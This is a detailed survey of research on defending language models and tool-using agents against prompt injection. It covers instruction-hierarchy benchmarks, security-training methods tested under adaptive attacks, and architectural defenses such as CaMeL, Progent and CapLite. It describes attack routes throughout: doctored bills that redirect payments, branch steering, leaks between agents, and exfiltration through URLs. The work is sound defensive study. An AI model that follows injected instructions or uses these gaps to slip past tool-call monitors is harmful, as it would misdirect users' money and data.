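*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models from 2024 or earlier on nine kinds of task. Larger models scored higher both with and without conflicting instructions, but in most families the gap between the two scores grew with size. General skill poorly predicted how well a model handled conflicts. Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o scored 92.3% and 91.9% with all instructions merged into one message, but 14.0% and 70.0% when a lower-priority instruction conflicted with the main one. Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o did better because OpenAI had trained it on the instruction hierarchy.

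The smaller GPT-4o mini, which reportedly had hierarchy training too, scored only 44.3% under conflict. If OpenAI trained both models the same way, the training worked better on the larger one. But the size of the difference depends on the scoring. GPT-4o mini scored 0% on *IHEval* tasks with a question injected into a tool result, yet a simple injection succeeded against it only 1% of the time in the *SecAlign* tests. *SecAlign* counts an attack as successful only if the response begins with the attacker's chosen word, while *IHEval* generally penalizes any response that carries out the injected instruction as well as the main one. A model that did the user's task first and then answered the injected question could therefore do well in the *SecAlign* tests but fail in *IHEval*.

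*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner size comparison. The researchers gave eight models pairs of incompatible instructions about style or format, such as writing in JSON or in plain prose. All eight followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict, so differences under conflict can't be due to inability. To measure the effect of the system role itself, the researchers took how often models followed the system's instruction over the user's, then subtracted how often they followed the same instruction when both were in the user's message.

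In Google's Gemma 4 family, this weight rose with size, from −3 percentage points in the smallest model to +19 in the next and +45 in the 31B model. Gemma-3-27B is close in size to the largest of these but scored only +2, probably because its chat format has no separate system role. Both Llama models scored below −25, meaning that they were less likely to favor an instruction when it came from the system.

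A small model may also be able to identify which instruction should take priority without following it. In Llama-3.1-8B, a simple classifier could predict from the model's internal state which instruction it would follow, with 97% accuracy. Balp-Straffon and colleagues adjusted that internal state and raised compliance with system instructions from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts. The model's low compliance therefore doesn't seem to be a hard limit of its size.

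These conflicts are between a developer and a user, and skill at resolving them doesn't necessarily carry over to resisting injections. Across 32 model configurations, McCauley and colleagues found average compliance of 84.6% when a user's request conflicted with the system's instructions, but only 69.6% when the conflicting instruction came from a tool result. Some models did well on the user conflicts and poorly on those from tools. Several also resisted unauthorized actions better than instructions to change the language or facts of their answer, which is more reassuring for an agent that makes payments than for one that summarizes documents.

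Even the strongest models have trouble with unfamiliar hierarchies. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes results from ManyIH-Bench, which ranks instructions on up to 12 levels. The best of ten frontier models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.7% of the tasks right. GPT-5.4 got 39.5%, although it scores above 99% on ordinary tests with two levels. Its training may have taught it a particular ranking more than a general ability to apply whatever ranking it is given.

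### Security and fidelity

A model can avoid following an injection by treating it as ordinary text or by ignoring it. Attack success rates don't distinguish the two, but the difference matters when a user wants an email translated in full, because a model that ignores the injection would leave that text out. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,168 examples that separates them. In one example, the user asks for a list of the universities in a document, which contains the injected question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that follows the injection answers "California", one that treats it as ordinary text adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out.

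*Security* is the share of examples in which the model does not follow the injected text. *Fidelity* is the share in which it does not ignore that text. Hermon and colleagues tested 48 configurations of models, defenses and reasoning settings, and none scored highly on both measures. These are some of the results without extended reasoning:

| Model | Security (%) | Fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9 | 92.3 |
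| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8 | 96.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 70.6 | 91.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.7 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4 | 90.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.3 | 77.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3 | 71.0 |

Hermon and colleagues conclude that scaling up a model trades security against fidelity rather than improving both. Claude Opus scores 16 points higher than Haiku on security and 10 points lower on fidelity. The larger Llama model shows the opposite pattern, while the larger Gemma model improves slightly on both measures. On this test, SecAlign training brings the 8B and 70B models to the same level of security.

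The definition of fidelity makes SecAlign look worse than it is. A model that follows the injection and fails the user's task still counts as faithful, because it didn't ignore the injected text. Undefended Llama 3.3 70B has the highest fidelity in the study, but it correctly processed the injected text as data in only 57.1% of examples. SecAlign raised that figure to 70.1%, and raised the 8B model's from 50.2% to 67.0%.

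The 8B model with SecAlign ignored the injected text in 26.1% of examples. In about 70% of these, the undefended model had followed the injection, and most users would rather lose a sentence than have the model obey it. The defended model still falls short of an ideal model, which would have kept the sentence without following it.

How much it matters to lose a harmless passage depends on the job. Hermon and colleagues give a rule for deciding whether to keep or drop a suspicious passage. If *C*₁ is the loss from dropping a harmless passage and *C*₂ is the loss from keeping a harmful one, the system should drop the passage when the probability that it is harmful exceeds *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂). For an agent that makes payments, a hijack might be 99 times as bad as a lost sentence, so the agent should drop anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. A translation service should keep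 nearly everything. A more capable model may estimate the probability better, but someone still has to supply *C*₁ and *C*₂.

Capable models look better in the study's smaller, 252-scenario test of tool-using agents. Gemini 3 Flash had 100% security and 72.6% fidelity, compared with 72.2% and 44.0% for undefended Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also beat both undefended Llama models on both measures. So the claim that scale doesn't move models past the frontier may not hold for agents, although these models differ in training as well as scale. SecAlign raised Llama 3.3 70B's security to 98.0% but lowered its fidelity to 31.7%.

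### Whether the cost is avoidable

Two newer methods aim to keep the security of this kind of training without the loss of usefulness. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) first traces that loss to two sources. Training changes how a model behaves even on ordinary questions with no injection, and a model trained to reject commands in tool results may also stop acting on legitimate guidance there. In one example, a user asks an agent to change a password. The original model finds the verification code through its tools and finishes the job. The defended model stops and asks the user for the code, despite an instruction to complete the task without help.

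RAISED uses a frozen copy of the model as a teacher, which generates tool-use tasks, solves them, and writes injections for some of the tool results. Many of the tasks require the agent to act on guidance from a tool. The model in training sees each task with or without the injections and learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities from the attack-free version. This keeps ordinary behavior nearly unchanged. On 500 benign questions, the trained model's most likely next token matched the original's 99.3% of the time.

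The following results are for Gemma-4-12B. SecAlign++ is the recipe used to train Meta-SecAlign. AgentDyn is a benchmark in which tool results may contain legitimate instructions that the agent must follow.

| Measure (%) | No defense | SecAlign++ | RAISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo attack success | 39.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| AgentDojo benign utility | 84.5 | 77.3 | 83.5 |
| AgentDojo utility under attack | 64.0 | 74.8 | 80.5 |
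| AgentDyn attack success | 53.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| AgentDyn benign utility | 61.7 | 45.6 | 60.0 |

On AgentDojo, RAISED reduced the number of user tasks completed by about one out of 97, compared with seven for SecAlign++. The difference is larger on AgentDyn, as one would expect if SecAlign++ makes the model reluctant to act on tool results. On Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, however, neither method reduced benign utility on AgentDojo.

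RAISED also seems to work without a strong model. Undefended Nemotron completed only 48.5% of AgentDojo's user tasks, and RAISED reduced its attack success rate from 11.7% to 0.5%. On the more robust Qwen3.8-27B, the rate fell from 5.8% to 0.9%, but none of the attacks on either model were adaptive.

Adaptive attacks can produce very different results. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) used them to test Meta-SecAlign, which two of the researchers had helped create. The table shows results for Qwen3.6-27B. SEP tests general requests, while AgentDojo and DTap test agents. In the rows with several attempts, the rate is the share of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

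| Attack success (%) | No defense | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, fixed attacks | 98.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| SEP, attacker model trained against the defense, 10 attempts | 98.1 | 94.0 | 1.8 |
| SEP, evolving search, 800 attempts | 100.0 | 93.7 | 13.3 |
| AgentDojo, evolving search, 800 attempts | 81.3 | 78.8 | 8.8 |
| DTap, fixed attacks | 50.8 | 45.9 | 7.6 |

Meta-SecAlign stops nearly all the fixed attacks on SEP, but a trained attacker breaks it within ten attempts on 94.0% of the same kind of task. For the 8B Llama version, the figure is 95.1%. The 99.3% security of the SecAlign models in the fidelity study is therefore less impressive, because those injections were also fixed.

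Chen and colleagues trace part of the weakness to the loss function. The SecAlign loss keeps the new model close to a frozen copy, π₀, that receives the input with the injection in it. This limits the improvement in security because the frozen copy is undefended and often follows injections. SecPO gives the frozen copy the clean input instead, replacing π₀(*y*|*x*) with π₀(*y*|*x* without the injection), so the loss keeps the model close to how it would have behaved without an attack.

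The other change is to train on stronger attacks. For each training example, an automated search makes 240 attempts to find an injection that works on the current model. Training on these attacks reduced adaptive attack success by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and the new loss reduced it by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. Benign utility on AgentDojo was 90.7% after training, compared with 89.7% before.

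SecPO worked about equally well on a weaker and a stronger model. Training cut the average success rate of three adaptive attacks from nearly 100% to 10.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 9.2% for Qwen3.6-27B. To save computing time, the researchers trained the Qwen model on injections that the search had found against the Llama model, so the stronger model got equally good results from training that wasn't tailored to it. This hints that stronger models learn more from such training, but the two models come from different families. In the earlier comparison of Llama models, the larger one stayed easier to break after Meta-SecAlign training.

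A well-trained 27B model can also resist attacks about as well as much larger ones. The 27B model's 7.6% attack success rate on DTap is lower than the 20.8% that Chen and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5, and close to a published 8.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The three models ran in different agent software, so their ranking could easily change if they all used the same software.

RAISED and SecPO show that a model can strongly resist injections without performing worse on ordinary tasks. They don't show that the loss of fidelity is avoidable, because both train the model to behave as if the injection weren't there. Under that training objective, the ideal translation of an email containing an injection would omit the injection, which Hermon and colleagues count as a failure.

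Hermon and colleagues gave the 8B SecAlign model further training in which processing the injected text as data ranked above ignoring it, and ignoring it ranked above following it. On document editing, a task absent from this training, the share of injections that the model ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, while the share it followed stayed at about 1%. The loss of fidelity thus looks largely avoidable against fixed injections, but the experiment didn't include adaptive ones.

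### More time to think

Reasoning time can vary while a model's weights stay the same, so comparing one model with thinking on and off avoids most of the problems of comparing different models.

In the fidelity study, security usually improved with more reasoning. Compared with the same models at little or no reasoning, average security rose by 6.3 percentage points at low reasoning, 9.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Fidelity fell by about one point at each level, so the models mostly became less likely to follow injections without ignoring many more of them. The effect was clearest for Gemini 3 Flash and the GPT-5.4 models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, low reasoning made both measures worse, and high reasoning brought only modest gains.

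Other comparisons don't agree on the direction:

| Model | Attack success with thinking (%) | Attack success without thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 30 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5 | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70 | 4.30 |

The Claude figures come from Anthropic's browser test, without additional safeguards. Thinking made attacks on Opus 4.8 almost twice as likely to succeed but made little difference for Opus 5.

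Thinking before acting should help a model follow the instruction hierarchy because, as Guo and colleagues point out, following it requires reasoning about subtle conflicts between instructions. Thinking first gives the model a chance to compare a command in a tool result with the user's request and notice, for example, that the user never mentioned a second payment.

One reason thinking might hurt is that it makes a model better at finishing tasks, including an attacker's. This could explain some of the disagreement between the tests. In the fidelity study, following an injection only meant answering a simple question, so being better at finishing tasks would make little difference. It could matter more in a browser, where the agent may have to take several steps for the attacker.

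This is unlikely to be the whole explanation for Opus 4.8. If thinking had no effect on how often it started following an injection, it would have finished at most 57% of the attacks it started with thinking off (17.8 divided by 31.5), even if it finished all of them with thinking on. A model as good at using a browser as Opus 4.8 probably wouldn't fail that often, so thinking probably also made it more likely to start following injections.

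This could happen through the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found, where a model may mistake injected text for its own earlier reasoning. A model that thinks at length may also restate an injected instruction. The instruction then becomes part of the model's own reasoning, so later steps may trust it and treat it as part of the plan. Nobody has tested whether this happened with Opus 4.8.

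The difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 suggests that the effect of thinking depends on how a model was trained. Defensive training that works with thinking off may not work as well with it on. Chen and colleagues turned thinking off in Qwen3.6-27B for both training and testing, and left reasoning models to future work, so SecPO's low attack success rates may not apply to the same model with thinking on. An operator who changes an agent's reasoning setting should test its resistance to attacks again, as they would after switching models.

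## What architectural defenses require the model to do

Most architectural defenses still need a model to do some of the work, such as planning the whole task before reading any data, or writing the rules that code then enforces.

The bill-paying task shows how the designs differ. The account number and the amount are in a file that the attacker may have edited. The agent could therefore make an extra payment that the user never requested, or send the requested payment to the attacker's account. Redirecting the requested payment is harder to block because the agent needs an account number from the file.

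| Design | What a model produces | What code enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-model pattern | Tool calls, chosen without seeing the results | The model that calls tools never receives untrusted text |
| CaMeL | A program for the whole task | Only calls in the program run, and each must pass policies that people wrote |
| FIDES | One call at a time, and choices about which data to look at | Labels on data, and policies based on the labels |
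| Progent | Rules about which calls to allow | Every call must match the rules |
| IPIGuard | A graph of tool calls | Only planned calls and extra read-only calls run |
| DRIFT | An expected path and a checklist | Calls stay on the path unless they only read data or a model approves them |
| CapLite | A list of planned calls | Calls that change anything must be on the list and use values from the user's request |

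### Keeping the planner away from the bill

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the *dual-model pattern* in 2023. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its two parts: a privileged model that can call tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the text but has no access to privileged tools. The bill payment would go like this:

1. The privileged model calls the file-reading tool. The harness stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
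2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to extract the account number and the amount. The harness stores these in two more variables.
3. The privileged model calls the payment tool with those two variables, and the harness fills in their values.

The attacker can't add a second payment, because the model that chooses the calls never reads the attacker's text. But the quarantined model does read that text, and if it returns the attacker's account number, the money goes to that account. Xu and colleagues point out that an injection can still choose the arguments of planned calls in the plain pattern.

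CaMeL adds a way to check the arguments passed to tools. Its privileged model writes a Python program for the whole task before any tool runs. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the values against policies that people wrote in advance. For example, a bank's policy could require the account number in any transfer to come from the user. The interpreter would then block payment of both doctored and genuine bills read from a file, because it checks where the account number came from, not whether the bill is genuine.

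Even without such policies, CaMeL is designed to provide *control-flow integrity*, which means untrusted data can't add tool calls that the program doesn't contain. The data can still affect which of the program's branches runs. If the program pays overdue bills at once and schedules the others for later, a false due date could make the agent pay a bill immediately. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a violation of control-flow integrity.

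CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that other researchers have shown the interpreter can treat a value as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition, for instance because a branch did not run. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels, which are indirect ways for information to leak.

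The protection can also fail when several CaMeL agents work together. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues with three CaMeL agents, an orchestrating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent, which was supposed to send it to a colleague. The database also contained an injection. The notification agent treated the orchestrator's message as its user's request, so its planner read the injection as a trusted instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the data to the attacker. The researchers' solution is to pass data between agents in variables that the receiving planner can't read, and to have the interpreter reject any message that contains tool output.

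### Labels in place of a full program

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, which lets the planner choose one call at a time. Every piece of data has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people allowed to read it. If the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, the label of *z* combines theirs:

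ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

The operation ⊔ combines two labels into the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is therefore untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read *x*, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read *y*, then only Bob and Carol may read a value *z* derived from *x* and *y*.

When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES hides it in a variable. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, or have a quarantined model answer a question about the text in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The planner can also read the full text, but its whole context then counts as untrusted, which limits what it may do next.

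*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main policies that restrict these calls. A *trusted action* policy allows a call only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context and the important arguments are trusted. A *permitted flow* policy allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it. Costa and colleagues found that without such policy checks, practical attacks still worked against every planner they tested, including FIDES.

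A planner that never inspects the bill can decide in a trusted context to make a payment, but the account number is still untrusted. If the policy requires a trusted account number, someone has to approve the payment. Kolluri and colleagues' Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES, can instead ask the user to endorse the data itself. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. However, endorsement gives the user more responsibility. Approving a single transfer risks one bad payment, but endorsing a doctored bill makes the attacker's instruction trusted, so later payments may go through without approval.

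FIDES also depends on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed version treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. A better model would not fix this mistake.

### Rules that a model writes for the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) protects an agent with a policy that restricts its tool calls. The agent still reads everything an undefended agent would. A model writes the first version of the policy from the user's request. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids matching calls. Code checks every call and blocks any that no rule allows. When a call is blocked, the agent gets an error message and can try something else.

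The first policy for the bill would allow the agent to read the named file. The account number is still unknown, so the model must either leave payments out for now or allow payments to anyone.

If it leaves them out, it has to propose a new policy after the agent reads the bill. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A solver, which is a program that decides logical questions exactly, checks whether the new policy *P*′ allows anything that the old one did not:

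*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

If this holds, the update only narrows the agent's permissions and takes effect automatically. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval. The agent's permissions therefore never grow without approval, a guarantee Shi and colleagues call *monotonic confinement*. However, an operator can automate the approval. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion to simulate a careless user.

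Monotonic confinement restricts changes to the policy but doesn't ensure that the original policy was strict enough. If the first policy allows payments to anyone, the attacker's payment is already allowed, and an update that permits payments only to the attacker's account would count as a narrowing.

### Planning the calls in advance

*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a model draw up a graph of tool calls before it reads any data. Each node is a call, and the edges show which earlier results it needs. The graph for the bill has one node that reads the file and another that sends money, with the recipient and amount marked as unknown. A model fills in the unknown values as the results arrive. It can also propose new calls, but code runs them only if they are read-only.

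This blocks a second payment, but the recipient of the planned payment is still blank. To keep the attacker's account number out of it, IPIGuard uses a *fake tool invocation*. It prompts the model to put any instruction it finds into a separate call, tells the model that the call succeeded, and never runs it. The model can then fill in the real payment as the user intended. The fake invocation is a model-level defense inside an architectural one. An and colleagues acknowledge that it occasionally fails.

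They also consider extra read-only calls safe, and they say some of the successful attacks in their tests were only visits to the attacker's website, which would do no real damage. Xu and colleagues disagree, because a request for a web page can carry the user's data in the address. Their argument is stronger, at least for agents that can open arbitrary web pages.

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) allows more changes to the plan. A model writes the shortest sequence of calls that should complete the task, along with a checklist of each call's parameters and where their values should come from. If the agent departs from this sequence to read something, the call goes ahead. If it departs to change data or contact someone, a model judges whether the call fits the user's request. If the call is approved, it joins the plan. Otherwise, the agent asks the user.

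Another model in DRIFT, the *isolator*, looks in tool results for instructions that conflict with the request, and code removes them before the agent's model sees them. If a bill has been doctored, the isolator should find the attacker's instruction, and if it doesn't, the validator should reject a second payment. Both steps depend on a model's judgment, so DRIFT can't guarantee that either will work.

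### Rules that no model writes

CapLite uses code to derive its policy from the tools' names and descriptions. Main verbs such as "get" and "search" mark a tool as read-only, while verbs such as "send" and "pay" mark it as one that changes something. If the code recognizes neither kind, it blocks the tool. The code also identifies *authority arguments*, such as a recipient, an amount or a web address, which determine whom or what a call affects. Each must exactly match a value in the user's request, so a request that mentions $100 does not authorize a payment of $1.

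Before it reads any data, the model still has to plan the calls that change anything. It can look up more information later, but it can't add, remove or reorder those calls. To fill a blank, it chooses from values that code has extracted from tool results. For an authority argument, code first drops any value that is not in the user's request. In the bill example, this leaves no account number to choose from, so CapLite has to ask the user.

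The attacker cannot add or redirect a payment without the user's approval. But if the user confirms the account number in a doctored bill without checking it, the attacker still gets paid. An injection can also influence dates and message text, because CapLite does not treat these as authority arguments.

Fixed rules can contain mistakes too. Xu and colleagues compared theirs with labels from a language model. The two agreed on which of 74 tools were read-only, but the rules treated 17 of 79 arguments as dates or settings when the model had labeled them as authority arguments, including a file-sharing permission. Such mistakes are the same in every run, so they are easier to find and fix than those in a policy that a model writes anew for every task.

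### Failing open and failing closed

A security artifact *fails open* if a mistake in it lets an attack through, and *fails closed* if a mistake only stops the user's task. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to what the artifact controls. Progent's policies, IPIGuard's graphs and DRIFT's paths determine what is allowed, so they fail open. CaMeL's programs determine what runs, so they fail closed. For example, if the model writes a program with a syntax error, the interpreter can't run it, so neither the user's task nor the attack is carried out.

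This distinction is useful, but it depends on more than the kind of artifact, since IPIGuard's graph and CaMeL's program are both plans. Suppose the user only wants a summary of a bill, but the model mistakenly plans a payment too. IPIGuard would allow the payment because it is in the graph. CaMeL's interpreter would still check it against a policy that the model didn't write. Without such a policy, as in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the program could send the money to whatever account the bill named. CaMeL therefore fails closed only to the extent that its policies cover the call.

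An artifact that determines what is allowed can also be too broad or too narrow. In Progent, an overly broad policy lets attacks through, and an overly narrow one blocks legitimate calls. Xu and colleagues found both problems when small models wrote the policies.

Code that people write can also fail open. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) tried 33 attack variants on four human-written monitors that check an agent's calls. A monitor with simple argument checks let 18 through, a more careful version let 6 through, and one that limited each task to specific permissions let 1 through.

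### What the agent writes

Most of these designs focus on tool calls, so an injection can still affect the text an agent produces. Even if the code blocks every bad transfer, the agent could tell the user in its final answer to send money to the attacker manually.

Xu and colleagues describe an injection in a travel review that was meant only to make the agent include a particular sentence in its answer. The undefended agent, Progent, IPIGuard and CapLite all repeated the sentence. CaMeL did not, because its privileged model never read the review, and DRIFT stopped without answering. CaMeL's text can still be unsafe when a user asks for a summary, because the quarantined model has to read the source and can be misled by it. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly left such harms out of scope. DRIFT's isolator is meant to catch them, but it relies on a model to do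 so.

A permitted call can also have harmful contents. Aljumaily and colleagues found that most of the attacks that got past their strictest monitor were of this kind, such as a false report, or an email to an allowed recipient with a link to a phishing site. They point out that stricter checks on arguments can't solve this problem. These attacks caused little harm in their simulations, but the harm score depended on the tool, not the content, so a false report always counted as minor, though it might not be in a hospital or a bank.

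### Two sources of lost utility

An agent may fail at a legitimate task under an architectural defense because the model made a mistake in the code or graph the defense requires it to write. It might call a function that CaMeL's interpreter doesn't support, or leave a necessary call out of an IPIGuard graph. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes.

The agent can also fail because the defense withholds information the planner needs. For example, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the tool descriptions in AgentDojo do not specify the format of what each tool returns. An ordinary agent doesn't need this information, because it sees the result before deciding what to do with it. But CaMeL's planner has to write the code that processes a result before it sees the result. If the tool returns a list of transactions, the code has to look up the account number under the right name, which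 could be "recipient", "payee" or something else. A stronger model might guess the name better, but it has no way to check.

The researchers therefore added the full return format to every tool description, as CaMeL's developers had done in their own tests. They consider this a small, one-time task for each set of tools. That is reasonable for a company that controls its tools, but an agent that connects to unfamiliar services can't rely on good documentation, so CaMeL's results with these longer descriptions may overstate how well it would work with unmodified tools.

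Documentation can describe the format of the results but not their contents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes a result showed that the task needed another step, which an ordinary agent could have added but a CaMeL agent could not. In other cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued as if the dates matched.

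A stronger planner can partly compensate for missing information by anticipating more of what might happen, though no planner can prepare for everything a file might contain. In one of the published runs, Anthropic's Fable 5 wrote a program that retried a failed query in a different form and checked its answer before finishing.

Letting the agent change its plan after reading restores some of the information, but it also gives the attacker more influence. Li and colleagues measured this trade-off with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo. With DRIFT's initial plan fixed, benign utility fell from 63.6% to 43.2%, and 2.1% of attacks succeeded. When a model could approve changes to the plan, benign utility recovered to 58.5%, but the attack success rate rose to 5.4%. Adding the isolator lowered that rate to 1.4%. Allowing new planned calls after reading also increased both benign utility and attack success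 in IPIGuard and CapLite, though only slightly in CapLite.

A policy can also prevent a task even when the planner knows everything it needs to. If the bank accepts only account numbers from the user, even a perfect model can't pay the bill on its own. Kolluri and colleagues argue that such cases make architectural defenses look worse than they are, because studies usually count a run as a failure if it needs approval, then compare the result with an undefended agent that never has to ask for it. They propose reporting the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals. Paying the bill fails at *k* = 0 but may succeed at *k* = 1. The user still has to approve the payment, but this measure separates tasks that need one approval from tasks the agent can't do at all.

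### Where a weaker model could be enough

Some of these designs use more than one model, so an operator could save money by giving the easier jobs to a weaker one. In CaMeL, the obvious candidate is the quarantined model, which only extracts or summarizes. The interpreter already treats its output as untrusted, so using a weaker model would not weaken control-flow integrity, but that model might misread the amount on a legitimate bill or write a false summary. The planner is a worse place to save money, because a bad program can make the whole task fail.

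IPIGuard tests different combinations of planner and executor. The planner draws the graph, and the executor reads the results and fills in the unknown values. Attack success is the share of 629 pairs of user and injection tasks in which the agent carries out the injected task.

| Planner | Executor | Benign utility (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.05 | 0.16 |
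| GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B | 51.55 | 3.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | 58.76 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 75.26 | 1.75 |

A stronger planner raised benign utility by 16.5 percentage points with either executor. An and colleagues recommend this upgrade because planning uses only about a fifth of the tokens. But a strong planner with a weak executor also had the highest attack success rate in the table. This is likely because the strong planner more often included the calls the task needed, such as a payment, and the weak executor then filled in the missing values with the attacker's. The weak planner may have looked safer because its graphs contained fewer calls for the attacker to redirect.

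In Progent, the model that writes the policy affects security more than the agent does, because code checks all of the agent's calls. A weaker model is therefore safer as the agent than as the policy writer. Shi and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and varied the policy writer. The attack success rate on AgentDojo was 39.9% without a defense and below 5% with every policy writer, but only the best writer reduced it to 1%. Narisetty and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B for both roles and measured a 4.2% attack success rate on parts of three AgentDojo suites. The one attack they aimed at the policy writer succeeded no more often, though they caution that it may have been weak.

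In DRIFT, fewer components can safely use a small model. Its isolator reads the attacker's text directly, and its validator can approve calls that were not in the plan, so a poor judgment by either one could let an attack through. CapLite can use a small model for every job without weakening its guarantee, because no model authorizes anything. If the model plans badly, a task such as paying a bill doesn't get done.

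## What architectural defenses cost weaker and stronger models

Xu and colleagues ran five architectural defenses on 15 open-weight models to measure how much the defenses reduce the ordinary work that models complete. Thirteen of the models have between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters, and the other two are Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each model filled every role in a defense that required a model, so the weak models had to write their own programs, policies and plans.

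Every model attempted AgentDojo's 97 user tasks without attacks and 949 pairs of user and injection tasks, once with each defense and once with none. The attack counts cover 929 of these pairs. In the other 20, the attacker only wants a sentence in the agent's answer, which CapLite does not try to prevent. These are the averages over the 15 models, with successful attacks added up:

| System | Benign utility (%) | Utility under attack (%) | Successful attacks (of 13,935) | Tokens per run |
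|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 59.4 | 50.2 | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8 | 40.6 | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1 | 35.7 | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7 | 34.9 | 214 | 28,100 |
| CapLite | 28.1 | 29.0 | 0 | 17,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9 | 27.2 | 20 | 93,700 |

On average, every defense reduced utility, and defenses that let more attacks through generally preserved more utility. With CaMeL, the agents completed fewer than half as many tasks as they did with no defense.

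The study has some limits. Xu and colleagues designed CapLite and had to adapt the other four systems to small models. They kept the original algorithms and prompts, but small details can matter a lot at this scale. For example, DRIFT's original code removes the first and last characters of each tool call on the assumption that they are brackets. Small models often leave the brackets out, and the agent then calls no tools. Xu and colleagues fixed this, but with the original code they would have measured a much larger loss of utility for weak models. They ran each configuration only once, on a single benchmark, with reasoning turned off. One user task is worth about one percentage point of benign utility, so differences of a few points mean little.

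### Points lost and share kept

Whether weaker models pay more depends on how one measures the cost. The simplest measure is the number of percentage points of utility that a model loses when someone adds the defense. Another is the share of its utility that it keeps. If *U* is the utility with no defense and *D* is the utility with it, then:

points lost = *U* − *D*

share kept = *D* / *U*

The two measures give very different pictures of what CaMeL costs three of the models under attack:

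| Model | No defense (%) | CaMeL (%) | Points lost | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.2 | 11.1 | 3.1 | 78 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 63.4 | 55.5 | 7.9 | 88 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.4 | 36.5 | 47.9 | 43 |

The weakest model loses the fewest points, largely because utility can't fall below zero and a model that starts near zero has little to lose (a *floor effect*). Qwen3-1.7B could have lost at most 14.2 points, even if CaMeL had stopped it from doing anything, while Qwen3.5-9B lost more than three times that many.

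The share kept corrects for the models' different starting points, and Gemma-4-12B does best by this measure. But a weak model's share is based on few successes, probably on the easiest tasks, such as looking up a single fact. If easy tasks are also easier to do under CaMeL, the share kept will make weak models look better than they would on the tasks that strong models do. A fairer test would compare two models only on tasks that both can complete without a defense. This should be possible because Xu and colleagues have released the outcome of every run.

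Both measures also depend on whether there is an attack. An injection can distract an undefended agent from the user's task, so a defense that neutralizes it recovers some utility. This makes the defense look cheaper. Without attacks, the same three models look like this:

| Model | No defense (%) | CaMeL (%) | Points lost | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.5 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 59 |
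| Gemma-4-12B | 81.4 | 53.6 | 27.8 | 66 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.8 | 32.0 | 61.8 | 34 |

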